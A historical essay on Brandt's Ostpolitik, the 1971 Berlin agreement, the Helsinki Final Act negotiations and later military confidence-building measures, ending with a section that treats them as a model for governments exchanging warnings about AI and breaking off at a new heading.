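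Some Soviet officials also disliked the arrangement. In another message published by the State Department, Rush told Kissinger that Falin suspected Abrasimov of trying to sabotage it by having his staff introduce awkward new texts.

In late June the Berlin agreement was progressing faster than Kissinger wanted. He told Rush to delay it, admitting that this would put Rush "in a tough spot with Falin and Bahr", but calling it "essential for our game plan". Rush promised to try to put off a final agreement until after 20 July. Kissinger was about to fly secretly to Beijing, and he probably wanted the trip announced while Moscow still needed something from him. Rush planned to prolong the talks on who would represent West Berlin abroad and what the Soviets would get in the city. He hoped to do so without "embarrassment with the Germans", which suggests that Bahr did not know the real reason for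 the delay.

On 17 August Bahr reported that only two points were still open and told Kissinger, "No more worries. Relax!" He thought their good connection had been "perhaps not the least important" reason for the result. Two days later Rush cabled that the "bureaucrats" at the State Department "have been foiled" (Rush, 1971, in *Cable from Ambassador Rush to Henry Kissinger*).

### The Berlin agreement

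The American, British, French and Soviet ambassadors signed the Quadripartite Agreement on Berlin on 3 September 1971. For the first time, the Soviet Union guaranteed unimpeded civilian traffic between West Germany and West Berlin. West Berliners could visit the East, and West Germany could represent them abroad. In return, the Western powers confirmed that West Berlin was not a constituent part of West Germany, although ties between the two could grow. The West German president would no longer be elected in West Berlin, and the Soviet Union could open a consulate general there.

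The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union still disagreed about whether the 1971 Quadripartite Agreement covered all of Berlin or just its western half, so most of the text refers to "the relevant area". The American and Chinese governments similarly gave the same AI talks two names in 2026.

In his next report to Congress, which the Nixon Foundation (2014) quotes, Nixon said that reunifying Berlin had not been feasible and that treating West Berlin as a separate entity had been unacceptable. He still had private doubts about Brandt. When he asked Rush whether the chancellor's wish for détente might lead him to concede too much, Rush said no, because Brandt saw a strong Western alliance as the basis for détente.

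The agreement did not end disputes over the city. In early 1974 Gromyko complained to Kissinger about a West German environmental office in West Berlin, according to the State Department's *German Democratic Republic—Berlin*.

### The votes of April and May 1972

By the spring of 1972 several deputies had left the coalition, largely over the eastern treaties, and Brandt had lost his majority. The Christian Democratic leader, Rainer Barzel, called a vote of no confidence on 27 April. He needed 249 votes to replace Brandt and got 247. At least two members of his own side must have failed to support him, and one of them, Julius Steiner, later said he had taken 50,000 marks from East Germany's secret police. The next day Brandt's budget failed on a tie of 247 to 247.

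Brandt could stay in office but lacked a working majority, so he negotiated with the opposition. The parties drafted a joint resolution stating that the treaties did not preempt a final peace settlement or create a legal basis for the existing borders. On 17 May the Bundestag approved the Moscow Treaty by 248 votes to 10, with 238 abstentions, and the Warsaw Treaty by 248 to 17, with 231 abstentions. Nixon arrived in Moscow for his summit five days later.

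The Soviet bloc had tried to help ratification. East Germany let West Berliners visit at Easter and Whitsun, before the Berlin agreement required it, which gave wavering deputies an idea of what they would lose by voting no. On 3 June the four powers signed the final Berlin protocol, and the Moscow and Warsaw treaties came into force the same day, which satisfied both linkages.

### The Basic Treaty

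Bahr then finished negotiating with East Germany. Brandt called an early election for 19 November, and his coalition won a comfortable majority. The two German states signed the Basic Treaty on 21 December 1972, agreeing to treat each other as equals, respect their common border and exchange permanent missions. Bonn refused to call the missions embassies because it still did not recognise East Germany as a foreign country.

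Washington now used linkage on Bonn's behalf. In February 1973 Nixon decided to delay talks with East Germany on diplomatic relations until West Germany had ratified its treaty with the East Germans, which it did that spring. West Germany's constitutional court upheld the treaty in July but ruled that governments in Bonn must not give up the goal of reunification. Both German states joined the United Nations in September.

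### Who set the pace

Both superpowers had moved toward negotiation before Brandt became chancellor, so it is too strong to say that Bonn forced them into détente. Nixon suggested talks on Berlin when he visited the city in February 1969, eight months before Brandt took office. Dobrynin proposed a date for the arms talks the day before the Bundestag elected Brandt, so Brandt's policy did not prompt those talks.

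Bonn did, however, set the pace on Berlin. In February 1970 Haig advised Kissinger not to take the talks to the National Security Council, writing that they had "picked up so much momentum" among the allies that the White House would look obstructive. Once Brandt had made ratification depend on a Berlin agreement, Washington could no longer treat the talks as a low priority without putting Brandt's whole policy at risk.

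Bonn could not deliver the Ostpolitik treaties without the consent of other powers, but American consent alone was not enough. With 248 votes in May 1972, Brandt could hardly have got the treaties through parliament without an agreement on Berlin. Britain and France had the same legal rights in the city as the United States, and Moscow had to concede civilian access and keep East Germany in line. Moscow made the latter easier in May 1971 by backing the removal of the East German leader, Walter Ulbricht, who had resisted a deal.

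If Nixon and Kissinger had refused an agreement, they would have had to explain to West Germans why they still could not reach their relatives. They had much more freedom over timing. In the summer of 1971 they made Brandt wait for the agreement he most needed, apparently without telling him why.

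## Western Europe and the Helsinki Final Act, 1972–1975

The Soviet Union asked for the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) mainly because it wanted other governments to accept the borders left by the Second World War. On 1 August 1975, thirty-five states signed the Helsinki Final Act, which declared Europe's frontiers inviolable. The Act also included three provisions that Soviet negotiators had resisted: frontiers could change by peaceful means, and the signatories would respect human rights and help divided families.

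The nine members of the European Community (the Nine) pressed hardest for these items. They were parties to the negotiation, and neutral states such as Finland and Switzerland did most of the mediating.

### A conference without the Americans

Soviet governments had been proposing a European security arrangement since 1954. At a meeting of foreign ministers in Berlin that February, Vyacheslav Molotov suggested a treaty among all the states of Europe, with the United States only as an observer, which would have left NATO with little purpose. Western governments wanted to rearm West Germany as part of their own defences and rejected the treaty. The proposal was an early wedge strategy, an attempt to divide an opposing alliance by offering its members different terms.

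The Warsaw Pact revived the idea in Bucharest in 1966 and in Budapest in March 1969. *The Helsinki Negotiations* (Kandiah and Staerck, 2006), a collection of papers and recollections from a British seminar, describes the Budapest appeal as a call for Eastern and Western European states to meet in 1970. The appeal did not mention the United States or Canada. Western governments insisted on including both, and the Warsaw Pact agreed in 1970.

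The Nixon administration did not want a conference. But members of Congress were pressing for cuts in American forces abroad, and in September 1972 the administration accepted the conference in return for exploratory talks on reducing forces in central Europe.

British officials at first called the Soviet proposal "an instrument of propaganda". Roger Beetham, a British diplomat posted to Helsinki, recalled in a statement for the seminar that his colleague Crispin Tickell then saw a chance to "turn the tables on Moscow" by demanding commitments on human rights in return. Beetham thought French officials cared less about human rights at that stage but liked the idea of a European position that differed from the American one.

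### How the Nine worked

In 1970 the Community's governments set up European Political Cooperation (EPC), a system for consulting each other on foreign policy outside the Community's treaties. The foreign ministers met regularly, senior officials called political directors prepared their meetings, and a subcommittee worked only on the CSCE. The governments decided by consensus, so none had to accept a position it disliked. Britain, Denmark and Ireland became full members of the Community in January 1973. Keith Hamilton, a Foreign Office historian who wrote the main paper in Kandiah and Staerck's volume, suggests that the conference gave Britain and its new partners a popular cause to unite around.

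The Nine usually agreed on a position among themselves before taking it to NATO, to which all of them except Ireland belonged. In February 1973 a West German official wrote that EPC could already "pre-programme" NATO's positions on the CSCE, according to Hakkarainen's chapter *Deutschlandpolitik at the Conference*.

Bonn adjusted its arguments to each audience. It told the Americans, British and French that a Soviet text on borders could harm their legal rights in Germany, and it told the Nine that the Community should want to keep frontier changes possible because a future European Union might also require them.

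The system worked well in a dispute over seating. The Finnish hosts planned to seat West Germany under F, for "Federal", and East Germany under G, which would have made East Germany look like the only Germany. On 20 November 1972, two days before the first meeting, the Community's foreign ministers agreed to support Bonn, and the other NATO members did the same the next day. West Germany then threatened to stay away. The Finns spent most of the night printing new name cards in French, which put both German states under A for *Allemagne*. The allies gave up nothing by helping, and Hakkarainen notes that they were harder to unite when their own interests were at stake.

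### Dipoli, Helsinki and Geneva

The conference had four phases: preparatory talks, a meeting of foreign ministers, a long drafting stage and a summit. Diplomats began the preparatory talks on 22 November 1972 at Dipoli, a conference centre just outside Helsinki, and finished them on 8 June 1973. Beetham recalled that the Russians had thought they might finish before Christmas.

At Dipoli the participants adopted the rule of consensus, under which a decision passed only if no delegation objected. This gave Luxembourg the same formal power to block a text as the Soviet Union had. Even a text that both superpowers supported could not pass if any of the other thirty-three governments objected.

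In January 1973 the Eastern delegations agreed to sort the proposals into numbered groups, which became known as baskets. Basket I covered security, including a list of principles for relations between states and advance notice of military manoeuvres. Basket II covered the economy, science and the environment. Basket III covered contacts between people, information, culture and education. The participants dealt with follow-up to the conference separately.

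Soviet negotiators wanted Basket III to be subject to the principle of non-interference in a state's internal affairs. They dropped this demand on 17 May 1973, apparently to avoid more delay. The participants then approved a twenty-page agenda, the Blue Book. The conference had to discuss every subject in it and could discuss no others. The Nine did much of their work at this stage, because Soviet delegates could still reject a particular text on families or newspapers but could no longer refuse to discuss the subject.

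The foreign ministers endorsed the Blue Book in Helsinki between 3 and 7 July 1973. More than 400 delegates began drafting in Geneva on 18 September. They held 2,341 official meetings and finished on 21 July 1975. By then the United States, Britain, France and West Germany had all changed leaders. Mid-level officials had kept the work going, often writing their own instructions.

Progress was slow partly because both sides wanted it to be, which Hamilton calls "competing procrastination". Western delegates delayed agreement on the Basket I principles, which the Soviet side wanted, so that they would have something to trade for Basket III.

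### One sentence about frontiers

The eastern treaties had allowed Germany's borders to be changed by agreement, and West German diplomats feared that Soviet leaders would use the CSCE to remove that possibility. They therefore wanted the Final Act to state that frontiers could still change peacefully. In October 1973 France submitted a draft of the principles, which it had coordinated with Bonn and then with the other allies. The draft included this statement in the principle on inviolable frontiers.

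On 5 April 1974 the drafting committee in Geneva approved the principle of inviolability of frontiers without the sentence on peaceful change. It put that sentence on a separate sheet, for delegates to place in "one of the principles" later. Bonn's lawyers thought the wording was dangerous on its own because it allowed frontiers to be changed "only in accordance with international law", and a Soviet lawyer might treat international law as an extra condition that German reunification could not meet.

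British diplomats called peaceful change "the one real bargaining counter which the West possessed" and blamed the West Germans, who they thought had suddenly stopped insisting on the link in March. Hakkarainen instead stresses that the West German delegation was isolated in a committee under pressure to show results. Both accounts may be right. The head of the delegation, Guido Brunner, had sent home an optimistic report in March, and Hans-Dietrich Genscher, who became foreign minister in May, thought his delegation had given away too much. Genscher came from Halle, in East Germany, and had helped draft the letter on German unity that accompanied the Moscow Treaty.

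The Nine agreed that the sentence belonged with inviolability but were reluctant to rewrite it, so Genscher turned to Kissinger. Early in July 1974 Kissinger told Gromyko that the sentence would need new wording if it went into a different principle, and wrote a version on a piece of paper. A few days later, on the eve of the football World Cup final, Genscher accepted it at a meeting near Munich and asked Kissinger to take it up with the Soviet ambassador. The main drafts were these:

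| Date | Who put it forward | What the draft said about changing frontiers | West German view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 April 1974 | Geneva committee | "only in accordance with international law through peaceful means and by agreement" | Unacceptable unless attached to inviolability |
| 26 July 1974 | United States | "through peaceful means and by agreement", with international law at the start of the sentence | Acceptable |
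| 26 September 1974 | Gromyko | "changed, in accordance with international law, only through peaceful means and by agreement" | Doubtful because of "only" |
| 17 February 1975 | Gromyko | "changed in accordance with international law, by peaceful means and by agreement" | Acceptable with one more comma |
| 17 March 1975 | United States, for NATO | "changed, in accordance with international law, by peaceful means and by agreement" | Accepted |

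The commas on each side of the phrase about international law made it parenthetical, so the sentence meant that frontiers could change peacefully and by agreement, and that such changes were lawful. Without the first comma, a reader could take lawfulness as a third requirement. Soviet officials accepted the comma on 1 March, and the sentence went into the first principle, on sovereign equality.

Bonn did not fully control the bargaining it had handed to the Americans. On 21 January 1975 American officials gave the Soviet embassy a fallback text without consulting the West Germans about the timing. The Nine, which had backed the West German position, had even less control. They heard about the final wording on 3 March, two days after Moscow had accepted it.

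### Families, newspapers and Soviet law

At Dipoli, West Germany volunteered to lead the West's work on human contacts. Millions of Germans had relatives on the other side of the border, and Brunner argued that détente should make frontiers easier to cross. When the foreign ministers met in July 1973, his delegation circulated a draft on reuniting families and another on working conditions for journalists. Italy, the Netherlands and Switzerland wanted fewer controls on foreign books and periodicals, and France wanted foreign libraries and reading rooms in major cities.

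Soviet diplomats said they could accept contacts of this kind if the contacts remained subject to each country's laws. They wanted the preamble to Basket III to say so, and Bulgaria proposed a draft that referred to "laws and customs". The Nine objected that such a clause would cancel everything after it.

In the spring of 1974 Kissinger and Gromyko agreed on a way around this. Finland would propose a compromise as if it were its own. The Soviet delegation might oppose it at first. The Americans would say nothing in the conference, to avoid arousing suspicion, and would later recommend it to their allies in private. Gromyko afterwards said, "We found a third country to introduce a compromise; the Finns volunteered."

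On 18 May, two of Kissinger's officials, Sonnenfeldt and Hartman, advised him to tell Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, that the United States could not "deliver" its allies on Basket III and could at most help find compromises (*Telegram From the Department of State to Secretary of State Kissinger*, 1974). They also said that promises on family reunification and access to foreign publications would be indispensable.

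The Finns put forward their text on 5 June. In the principle on non-intervention, states would respect each other's "legislative and regulatory systems". The preamble to Basket III would then refer to all the principles, so domestic law would apply indirectly to human contacts. The Nine met that day and decided the phrase was "absolutely out of the question".

Six days later Genscher asked Kissinger what the Soviet government thought of the Finnish proposal. According to the State Department's record, Kissinger replied, "I have no way of knowing". In fact he had agreed the plan with Gromyko. A West German diplomat told the Nine about the conversation, which seems to have strengthened their suspicion of a superpower deal, and the American delegation in Geneva had to be less active. The delegation told its allies that there was no such deal.

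The neutral and non-aligned states (Switzerland, Austria, Sweden, Finland, Cyprus, Malta and Yugoslavia) then proposed that each state should have the right "to determine its own laws and regulations". They moved this right from the principle of non-intervention to the less threatening one of sovereign equality, and wanted delegates to approve it together with the preambles to Basket III. The Americans had been nudging Soviet diplomats in the same direction. On 22 June, Sonnenfeldt and Hartman (1974), in *Telegram From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva*, told the delegation to encourage the move to sovereign equality.

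NATO's delegation heads still refused the package on 27 June. A French diplomat complained that the West would be conceding both halves of it, since it had never wanted such a preamble. The delegates reached a compromise before the summer break at the end of July. The Final Act's first principle lets each state "determine its laws and regulations", but the tenth requires states to respect international law and carry out the Final Act when they use that right. Soviet leaders therefore got their reference to domestic law, though in a weaker form than they had arranged with Kissinger.

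The passage on families took until December. The Soviet side objected, among other things, to letting emigrants take their savings. In the final version, governments promise to treat requests for family reunification "in a positive and humanitarian spirit", give priority to the old and sick, and lower fees where necessary, but they do not grant a right to leave. Emigrants may take their household goods.

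Other Western proposals became much vaguer. Switzerland had wanted governments to "guarantee unhindered reception" of foreign broadcasts. In the Final Act, they only noted that radio broadcasting across borders had grown and hoped that this would continue. Hamilton's statement that the Final Act included arrangements to end jamming therefore overstates what was agreed.

### Kissinger's view of the conference

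Kissinger disparaged the conference to both European ministers and his own president. He told Genscher that its substance "bores me to death". Over dinner in Ottawa, he told the British, French and West German foreign ministers that he would be surprised if ten people still understood the document half an hour after its signature. On 15 August 1974, he told Gerald Ford, who had been president for six days, that "we never wanted it but we went along with the Europeans". He called it meaningless and "a grandstand play to the left".

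Kissinger and the West Europeans disagreed partly about what diplomacy could do. Kissinger thought the idea of changing the Soviet system through Basket III was "absurd". He valued the conference mostly for the concessions Soviet leaders might make elsewhere in return for it. On 31 May 1974 he told Nixon that they were holding it up until the president got to Moscow, and suggested trading it for progress on force reductions. Tickell complained that Kissinger did not understand the "genuinely idealistic element in the European approach" and that, like his hero Metternich, he wanted stability for its own sake.

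But Kissinger also had a sensible concern about bargaining. The Soviet side most wanted the talks to end with a summit, and West European leaders seemed likely to agree to one eventually. He feared that they would start out tough, tire of the deadlock and concede the summit without getting anything in return. In London in early July 1974 he urged James Callaghan, the British foreign secretary, to agree on a list of demands with the other allies and tell the Russians that the West would attend a summit if they accepted it. He predicted that the allies would get 95 per cent of what they asked for. Callaghan answered that they should ask for 105. Kissinger also warned of "an enormous price" if the West seemed to be deliberately obstructing the talks.

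The Nine produced a paper, but Arthur Hartman, the State Department's senior official for Europe, thought it "hardly more than a checklist". It listed twelve subjects for Basket III, including all the difficult ones. Hartman explained that the governments would be in trouble at home if the press learned they were retreating on demands they had not yet seriously discussed with the Russians. He also noticed that they became more suspicious the more Washington talked about time.

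The West Europeans had reason to be suspicious. On 4 July Kissinger told the NATO allies that the United States would not press them on the content of an agreement or on a summit. On 12 July he told Dobrynin by telephone that he was "so busy doing your work in the European Security Conference" that the two of them had lost touch. He said he thought he had "broken the back" of the summit question, and asked Dobrynin not to repeat it.

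### Private offers and pressure on Washington

Soviet leaders negotiated formally with all the participants but also tried to deal with the main Western governments one at a time. In January 1973 Brezhnev used Bahr's back channel to offer Brandt some flexibility on the agenda in return for concessions on borders. He sent similar messages to Nixon and to Pompidou, the French president. He wrote to all three again in April, asking for a quick end to the preparatory talks and a summit that autumn.

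Brezhnev sometimes tried to separate Western leaders from their own diplomats. In March 1974, by his own account, he showed Pompidou a French proposal that would have let France open a cinema in the Soviet Union under French rules. Pompidou was surprised and promised to have it withdrawn. In October Schmidt, Brandt's successor, told Brezhnev privately that overambitious diplomats were to blame for the trouble in Basket III, and that he had ordered his delegation to take no further initiatives there.

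Gromyko tried to confuse the allies about each other's positions on peaceful change. In September 1974 he told Kissinger that the West Germans called the new sentence an American draft, which implied that only Washington stood in the way. He gave Genscher a counter-proposal in New York, then told him in Moscow a month later that this version had been wrong. Günther van Well, the senior West German official on the issue, accused the Russians of doing this deliberately to isolate his country. The confusion did some damage, and in November American officials said the sentence had been presented as an American proposal by accident and that the Europeans should take responsibility for it. Genscher and Kissinger cleared this up in December.

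Brezhnev pressed Washington hardest. In a letter of June 1974 he complained to Nixon that trivial questions were holding up the conference and called for a "strong political impetus" from the top. Three weeks later, in Moscow, Gromyko told Nixon that he had more influence over his allies than he was showing, and that supporting the Finnish text was "a matter of honor". Nixon could offer little. "We are trying to bring our allies along but we can't dictate to them," he said, though he had promised Brezhnev a year earlier that the conference would be over by the end of 1973.

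Soviet leaders seem to have found this hard to believe, perhaps because their own allies usually did as they were told. They had also misjudged the rules of the talks. A deal with Washington had settled many issues in the previous few years, but now the Americans needed the consent of governments that had already agreed on an answer.

### Where the allies held and where they split

Prior coordination made it harder for any one government to change its mind quietly, and it could restrain even the larger members. Bahr wanted a permanent follow-up body in West Berlin, partly to tie the United States to the city, but the Nine rejected a permanent political body early in 1974. When Bahr protested, the foreign minister, Walter Scheel, told him that Bonn could not suddenly abandon Western solidarity over the issue.

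The Nine could also change the American position. Italy wanted a separate declaration on the Mediterranean, which the United States opposed. Kissinger dropped his objection in June 1974, after West German officials made clear that the Nine had taken a common position.

The consensus rule helped because it made refusal easy. A government could block the Finnish text by continuing to withhold its agreement, without breaking publicly with Washington or winning a vote, and several others usually withheld theirs too. The rule was less convenient at the end, when Malta alone could delay the summit over wording on the Mediterranean. Western governments were also under less time pressure than Brezhnev, who wanted a date for his summit, because few of their voters were paying attention to Geneva.

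Western European governments tended to split when one of them had something particular to gain. During Brezhnev's visit to France in December 1974, the French agreed with him on new wording for one of the short preambles in Basket III. France's partners refused to accept it, to general embarrassment. The British found the West Germans "secretive and unreliable" on the issues that mattered most to them.

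Bonn also cared much less about information than about reuniting families. Genscher said privately in July 1974 that the West should drop half of its demands in Basket III. Once delegates settled the passage on family reunification that December, West Germany had most of what it wanted, and French officials concluded that they could expect little help from Bonn to get more.

### The last bargain

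By the spring of 1975 many questions in Basket III were still open. Soviet negotiators had been reluctant to concede anything because they expected each concession to bring another demand, as one of them had admitted to Hartman the previous summer. To ease this fear, Michael Alexander, a British negotiator, suggested a "global solution" in which the West would present its remaining requests on human contacts and information as a single package and promise to ask for no more. If the Russians refused, they would face indefinite delay, with no assurance of better terms later.

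The other Western delegations accepted the plan, and Kissinger presented the package to Gromyko. Once the Soviets accepted it, only a manageable number of points were left to settle. The deal was similar to the trade Kissinger had been recommending since 1974, but it came after another year of waiting, when Brezhnev was hoping for a summit in July.

The leaders met in Helsinki from 30 July to 1 August 1975. Harold Wilson, the British prime minister, said the gathering made the Congress of Vienna look like a "well-dressed tea party". Aldo Moro signed the Final Act both for Italy and as president of the European Community's Council, so the Community appeared in a document signed by governments that had long refused to recognise it.

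The Final Act contains ten principles, including the inviolability of frontiers, non-intervention, self-determination and human rights. The Nine had worked to get the last two listed separately. The economic and scientific provisions of Basket II caused fewer disputes. The signatories agreed to meet again in Belgrade in 1977. The Final Act's main effect on Eastern dissidents came later.

Many people thought the Soviet Union had won at Helsinki. The columnist William Safire called the meeting a "Super Yalta" that would put an American seal of approval on Soviet domination of Eastern Europe. Sir Terence Garvey, Britain's ambassador in Moscow, wrote that Soviet leaders would present the Western signatures as confirmation that NATO would not try to change Europe's borders. He did not expect the sentence on peaceful change to stop them.

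### Who deserves the credit

Historians disagree about how much the Nine achieved. Angela Romano's *From Détente in Europe to European Détente* (2009) argues that the Nine led the West in the negotiations and used them to pursue a more ambitious détente than the superpowers wanted, one that might gradually change the East. Daniel Möckli's *European Foreign Policy during the Cold War* (2009) treats the conference as an early success for EPC when Washington showed little interest.

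Others spread the credit more widely. Beetham attributes the result at Dipoli to "British-led determination, supported by some remarkably determined Neutrals". In *Neutral Power in the CSCE* (2009), Thomas Fischer makes a longer case for crediting the neutral and non-aligned states. Brezhnev told Nixon that understanding between their two countries had always been "of prime importance for moving the Conference ahead".

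The history of the two texts partly supports each view. Kissinger, Gromyko and Genscher settled the sentence on frontiers largely among themselves, though Hakkarainen concludes that this was an exception to the usual practice of working through the Nine and NATO. The neutral states supplied the formula on domestic laws, but they were revising a plan that the superpowers had begun. Romano and Möckli's arguments are strongest on the agenda and on the Nine's refusals. If the Nine had accepted the Finnish text in June 1974, Soviet negotiators would have secured protection for domestic law before agreeing to any text on reuniting families.

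## Military confidence-building measures as a model for AI

Besides its principles on frontiers and domestic law, Basket I of the Final Act contained a short document in which the thirty-five governments promised to warn each other before large military exercises. Diplomats call such a promise a *confidence-building measure*, an agreed step that makes a state's conduct easier to interpret without limiting its forces. Eleven years later the same governments agreed to make these warnings compulsory and to admit foreign inspectors. The rules are therefore an obvious model for governments that distrust each other and want to exchange warnings about AI.

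### Notice of exercises in 1975

A military exercise is good cover for an attack because the troops are already out of their barracks. All the CSCE states worried about this, according to an account of the rules' origins by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), the CSCE's name since 1995. The smaller European countries pressed hardest for the measures in Geneva, according to an American government paper held by the Ford Library Museum.

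The NATO allies had their own reasons. NATO's *Draft Study on Confidence Building Measures* (1979), a confidential paper since declassified, recalled that the allies had wanted something concrete in a part of the agenda that was otherwise all declarations. They also hoped to make the secretive Soviet military a little more open. They deliberately left out limits on military activity and made sure that the rules would not interfere with NATO's plans for reinforcing Europe.

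In the CSCE's *Final Act* (1975), governments said they would give at least 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. A notice had to state the purpose, the countries taking part, the number and type of forces, the area and the rough dates. States could also give notice of smaller exercises and large troop movements. They would invite foreign observers "voluntarily and on a bilateral basis", and the host decided how many could come and what they could see.

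The Soviet Union was expected to report only exercises within 250 kilometres of its European frontiers. Reporting was on "a voluntary basis", and nobody had a right to check compliance.

### The first years of practice

By early 1979, governments had reported every exercise above the threshold. NATO countries had reported thirteen, Warsaw Pact countries nine and Switzerland one. NATO officials found that the Warsaw Pact had reported all of its large exercises, which is good evidence because they had little reason to flatter the other side. The Soviet Union even reported an exercise in the Caucasus that lay outside the required area.

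The Warsaw Pact countries did little more than the minimum. Of the 24 optional notices of smaller exercises that NATO counted, 22 came from NATO, neutral or non-aligned countries. Hungary gave the other two in 1976, one a day before the exercise and one on the day itself. No government gave notice of a major troop movement.

Observers fared worse. Many of those who went to Warsaw Pact exercises were there for a few hours and got poor briefings and a staged demonstration. Until the second half of 1977, the Warsaw Pact countries refused invitations to NATO exercises, perhaps because attending would have seemed to endorse the exercises. The Soviet Union then accepted an invitation and began to treat observers at its own exercises somewhat better.

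The Reagan administration later accused Moscow of breaking its promise by giving inadequate notice of Zapad-81, a very large exercise held in 1981. Even before that, in 1979, NATO officials thought it was too early to tell whether the measures had increased confidence, and doubted that they would help much in a crisis.

### Inspectors at Stockholm

The next negotiations opened in Stockholm in January 1984, under a mandate that required the new measures to be militarily significant, binding and verifiable. A week later the NATO countries proposed 45 days' notice, much lower thresholds and on-site inspection. The Soviet Union and its allies preferred general declarations, and the two sides spent the first eighteen months arguing over which approach to take, according to the history published with the text in the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence-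 and Security-Building Measures*.

A substantial agreement looked possible only in the late summer of 1986, when the Soviet Union showed that it would accept inspection. In the last three days, the main dispute was over how large an exercise had to be to require notice and observers. NATO accepted higher thresholds than it had wanted and the Soviets lowered theirs slightly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*. The American and Soviet ambassadors, Robert Barry and Oleg Grinevsky, helped settle the last points on a Sunday morning. The conference had to end on 19 September, so the delegates stopped the clock that evening and finished on the 22nd.

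| | Final Act, 1975 | Stockholm Document, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises that require notice | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Length of notice | 21 days | 42 days, plus a yearly calendar |
| Observers | At the host's discretion | Host must invite all states from 17,000 troops |
| Inspection | None | On request, up to three a year per state |
| Soviet territory covered | 250 km from European frontiers | As far as the Urals |
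| Status | Voluntary | Politically binding |

The Stockholm rules also barred governments from holding exercises of more than 40,000 troops unless they had listed them by 15 November of the previous year. For exercises of more than 75,000 troops, the deadline was a year earlier.

Under the 1975 rules, a government planning an exercise of 15,000 troops did not have to tell anyone, because the threshold was 25,000. It could choose to give notice, as Hungary did for an exercise of the same size in 1976, but Hungary gave its neighbours at most a day's warning. Foreign observers could attend only if invited, and inspectors could not come at all.

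Under the 1986 rules, a government planning a 15,000-troop exercise for 1 June would have to notify all the other states by 20 April, provided the troops formed a division or at least two brigades or regiments. It should already have listed the exercise in the calendar it sent out the previous November. The notice would give the numbers of troops, tanks, guns and helicopters, with map coordinates for each phase. The government would not have to invite observers, because that requirement starts at 17,000 troops.

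Any state that doubted the notice could request an inspection, and the host had to agree within 24 hours. Up to four inspectors could enter the country within 36 hours of the request and spend 48 hours inspecting the area from the ground, the air or both. The host could dispute the reasons for the request but could not delay the inspection because of the dispute. It could refuse only if it had already accepted three inspections that year, or one from the same state. It could close sensitive sites, but not to hide the exercise.

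The notification rules had gaps. The threshold applied to a single exercise under one operational command, so two separate exercises of 7,500 troops each would not have required notice. If commanders ordered an exercise without warning their own troops, the government had to notify the other states only when it started. Many armies were also too small for the rules to matter much. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that at least eleven states, including Italy and Sweden, had no exercises large enough to list for 1987.

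### How the voluntary rules helped

The Final Act stated that experience with the measures "could lead to developing and enlarging" them. The Stockholm text appears to respond to ten years of complaints about observers. It required hosts to brief observers at the start and every day, give them a map, show them the main units and let them talk to commanders. East German and Polish delegates had objected that NATO exercises in West Germany were open only to representatives accredited in Bonn, and the Stockholm text let each invited state choose whom to send.

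Because notification was voluntary, the Soviet military also found it easier to accept that other governments had a right to know about its exercises. NATO officials thought this was an important advance in itself. By 1984, delegates could argue about numbers and procedures because their governments had all sent or received notices without serious consequences.

Soviet leaders had resisted on-site inspection for decades and accepted it only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, so practice with the voluntary rules was not enough by itself to bring in inspectors. Without that change, the rules might well have stayed voluntary. They gave the negotiators at Stockholm something to improve, which was most useful once Soviet interests had changed.

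### The Vienna Documents and Russia

The CSCE states adopted the first Vienna Document in 1990 and have revised it several times since. It added a yearly exchange of information about armed forces, with visits to check that information, and later versions lowered the threshold for giving notice of military activities to 9,000 troops. Under the 1999 version, states made around 150 inspection and evaluation visits a year, according to the OSCE's *Meeting of the Heads of Verification Centres*. By then, inspections were routine work for specialised agencies.

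Updating the rules proved harder. The 2011 revision, which still applies, ended an eleven-year deadlock, as the OSCE noted in *Vienna Document 2011*. Any of the OSCE's 57 member states can block a change, under the same consensus rule that protected the Nine in Geneva.

On 26 January 2022 Russia told the OSCE's military forum about an exercise with Belarus and said it was below the threshold for notice. A week later it dismissed fears of an invasion of Ukraine as "hysteria". Other states then used the Vienna Document to demand an explanation of unusual military activity, and Russia stayed away from every meeting this required, according to the British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Russia must engage in credible risk management to prevent miscalculations* (2026). On 10 February Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania asked Belarus for the numbers of troops and weapons in the exercise.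 Russia's ambassador in Minsk said on television that the forces were below the limit and there was "nothing to worry about", according to an online encyclopaedia's article on the *Vienna Document*. Russia invaded Ukraine two weeks after the Baltic request, partly from Belarus.

Russia's refusal to answer served as a warning, but the rules could do no more, because they exist to prevent accidental war and Russia was planning a deliberate one. *Assessing the OSCE Toolbox* (Glod 2025), a European Leadership Network study, argues more generally that such tools help when the trouble comes from misunderstanding or miscalculation, or when the parties are still open to de-escalation.

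She concludes that the invasion has made many of the OSCE's military tools ineffective. In an annex, the European Leadership Network (2025) rates the Vienna Document "partly effective; weakened by political divides". Britain used the military forum in 2025 to ask Russia about incursions into NATO airspace, and was still waiting for answers in February 2026. In June 2026 the OSCE's secretary general, Feridun Sinirlioğlu, proposed modernising the Vienna Document and similar instruments so that states would share current instead of historical data on military activity, according to Vindobona's *OSCE Security Conference in Vienna Seeks New Approaches to Arms Control* (2026). Russia's envoy to the OSCE, Dmitry Polyansky, said in September that he did not expect early discussion even of the causes of Europe's security crisis, according to Sputnik's *West not Ready to Address Europe's Security Crisis*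 (2026).

### The OSCE's cyber measures

Between 2013 and 2016, the OSCE states agreed on sixteen voluntary confidence-building measures for cyberspace. These are the closest to an intermediate case between tanks and AI, because a state can photograph another state's tanks but not its malicious code. The measures include exchanging national strategies and doctrines, and reporting software vulnerabilities.

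It is harder to establish how far governments have used these measures. Glod ranks them among the OSCE's six most valuable tools and describes the cyber group as one of the few OSCE working groups that still function despite the tensions. The group has some value because Russian and Western officials sit in it together. But its meetings do not show that governments have warned each other about attacks, and there is little public evidence that the measures have ever calmed a crisis.

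The cyber measures, the last of which are ten years old, remain roughly where the manoeuvre rules were in 1975, and no agreement like the one reached in Stockholm has strengthened them. One reason is that governments which distrust each other will describe their doctrines and the organisation of their cyber forces but will not let each other watch a cyber exercise, according to research cited by Miotto (2025) in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*. An army can show observers its tanks without losing them, but a cyber unit that shows how it gets into a network may lose its access.

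### What governments would notify

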